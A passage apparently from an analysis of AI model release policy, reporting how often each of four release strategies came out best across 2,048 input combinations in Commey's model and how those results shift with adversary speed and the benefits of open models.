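Any of the four policies can therefore be the best one, depending on how much harm opportunists do, which is among the hardest inputs to measure. People who agree on how fast China or a criminal group will catch up could still disagree about release because they expect different amounts of casual misuse.

Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Publishing with safeguards was best in 44 per cent of them, defenders first in 31 per cent, controlled access in 18 per cent and publishing with few safeguards in 7 per cent. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 8 per cent with narrower ranges and in 32 per cent with wider ones.

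The ordinary benefits of open models, such as privacy and local control, affected how often controlled access was best at least as much as the adversaries' speed did. Controlled access was best in 25 per cent of combinations when adversaries were slowest and 13 per cent when they were fastest. It was best in 32 per cent when the benefits of open models were smallest and 7 per cent when they were largest.
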